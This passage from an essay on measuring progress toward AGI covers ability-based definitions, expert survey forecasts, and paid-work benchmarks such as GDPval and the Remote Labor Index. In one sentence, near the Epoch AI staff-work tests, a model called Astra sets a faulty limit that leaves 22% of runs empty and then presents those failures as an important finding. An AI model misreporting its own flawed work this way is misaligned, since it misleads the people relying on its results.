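Some researchers have tried to avoid the arbitrariness of task lists by listing abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential account of the structure of human mental abilities. It has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

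- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Auditory processing includes recognising speech and producing a natural voice, so it overlaps with the transcription and voice-acting tasks of 2016. The list covers only mental abilities, so it excludes folding laundry and running a race.

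By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. A tally of separate tasks could easily miss this weakness, since hardly any of the 2016 tasks require a system to remember what happened last week.

The total is easy to misread, though. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, but it would be frustrating to work with because it would have to relearn the job every day. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AGI as a score of 100%, but people still misread the total when they treat GPT-5's 57% as the share of the distance to AGI it has covered. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues mentions another way of scoring the same results that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%.

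The ten areas also come from research on how people's abilities vary. A machine could have weaknesses that human tests don't measure, because no healthy adult has them. The list is more systematic than the one from 2016, but it relies on the same assumption that abilities that occur together in people will also occur together in machines.

### Tasks and jobs

AI researchers themselves seem to distinguish sharply between doing every task and doing every job. Besides HLMI, which concerns every task, the AI Impacts surveys asked about full automation of labour, when machines can do the same for every occupation. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%, from Grace and colleagues:

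| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is surprising, because an occupation is presumably a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task in 2047, it's hard to see what would keep them from doing some occupations until 2116. Both questions also asked what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

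Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in ways that could matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have given dates for when employers would actually adopt AI.

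The occupations respondents named make the effect of thinking about specific jobs seem especially plausible. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in computing and mathematics. The respondents were AI researchers, and people probably see more of the hidden difficulties in work like their own.

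Another question in the same survey supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far AI had come towards human level in their own field, and extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years forecast for full automation.

Even if the exact gap comes mostly from the wording, jobs do involve more than a set of separate tasks. If AI takes over 30 of the 40 hours a designer works each week, the designer can handle four times as many projects, but the employer still needs a person for the remaining quarter of the work on each one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues make a similar distinction with the example of an AI that does half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

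Reliability also matters more in a job than on a list of separate tasks. If a project has 20 steps and AI does each correctly 95% of the time, it will complete all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. A list that scored each step separately would look nearly complete.

Automating one part of a job can also change what the rest requires. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of a podcast whose hosts prepare their questions in advance. If AI became better at writing questions, the hosts would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions on the spot. Ho thinks the difficult part of a job can keep changing for a surprisingly long time, and that people often don't know what the next difficulty will be until they reach it.

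Some obstacles are too mundane to appear on a list of milestones. In early 2026, Ho asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, part of a publishing process that takes about two hours. One agent had trouble copying and pasting, and another moved the main text but invented the footnotes. Newer agents are probably better at this, but the example shows that a system that excels at hard, well-known tasks can struggle with an easy one.

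### Tests built on paid work

Several organisations now build tests from work that people are paid to do, which avoids some of the bias in a list of milestones. OpenAI's GDPval, created with the help of hundreds of experts, covers realistic tasks from many American occupations. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the test was released, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

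Ho concludes that GDPval falls short as an early sign of automation. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks that testers can run and score quickly, which favours clean, self-contained ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but companies would need time to reorganise even around a system that could do all their work. Muted economic effects a few months later therefore aren't strong evidence that the test was wrong.

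The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects instead of short tasks. Its 240 projects span 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They were worth more than $140,000 in total, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth about $600. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

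The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results from 2026, which imply the numbers of projects in the last column:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

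A sixfold rise in less than a year is very fast, though not all of it is due to better models. The Center for AI Safety also improved the setup for the three newest models, adding a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the money runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. Because there were only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do considerably better.

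Failed work often looks good at first. For one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client would discover this only by opening the model in the right software.

Automatic judges often miss such problems. The organisers built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall rate matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems. It then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. Its ranking of the models was still nearly correct. An automatic judge can therefore be useful for comparing models even when it greatly overestimates how much of the work they can do.

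The index also provides direct evidence of uneven ability. A model's success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer, so time horizons are a poor measure of ability at this work. Current models fail at transcribing music and at testing a game while playing it, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Yet they finish some digital art and programming work in minutes when a person would need hours.

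Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong and colleagues found that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They regard this as a failure because a manager would reject or revise all of the work if an employee submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

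That score understates progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but the average then leaves out those successes. Even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November follow-up.

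### Verifiable and open-ended work

Models in the Epoch AI study did better on clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from examples of the organisation's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

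Judging by the available scores, AI has improved both on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that people have to judge, but the gap between them seems to have grown. On FrontierMath, where a program can check the answers, the best score rose from 41% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance projects, the best rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% over a roughly similar period. The gap grew from about 38 percentage points to 78. It also widened when measured by the odds of success, which rose about 23-fold in mathematics and sevenfold on freelance projects. The comparison is rough, because the freelance result comes from an older model and a setup that changed along the way.

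AI may still become able to do open-ended work. A sevenfold increase in the odds every year would take the automation rate from 16% to more than 90% in about two years. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue, and the remaining projects may be harder to automate than those AI has already done.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit the effects on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Their argument about organisations could be right even if AI becomes able to do every task, because it concerns how people use AI.

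The argument about open-ended tasks applies more directly to the 2016 list, whose tasks mostly have a fairly definite result. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test as models improve. If reviewers began to accept papers by agents that developers hadn't trained for the test, that would be better evidence of general ability than several more completed tasks on the 2016 list.
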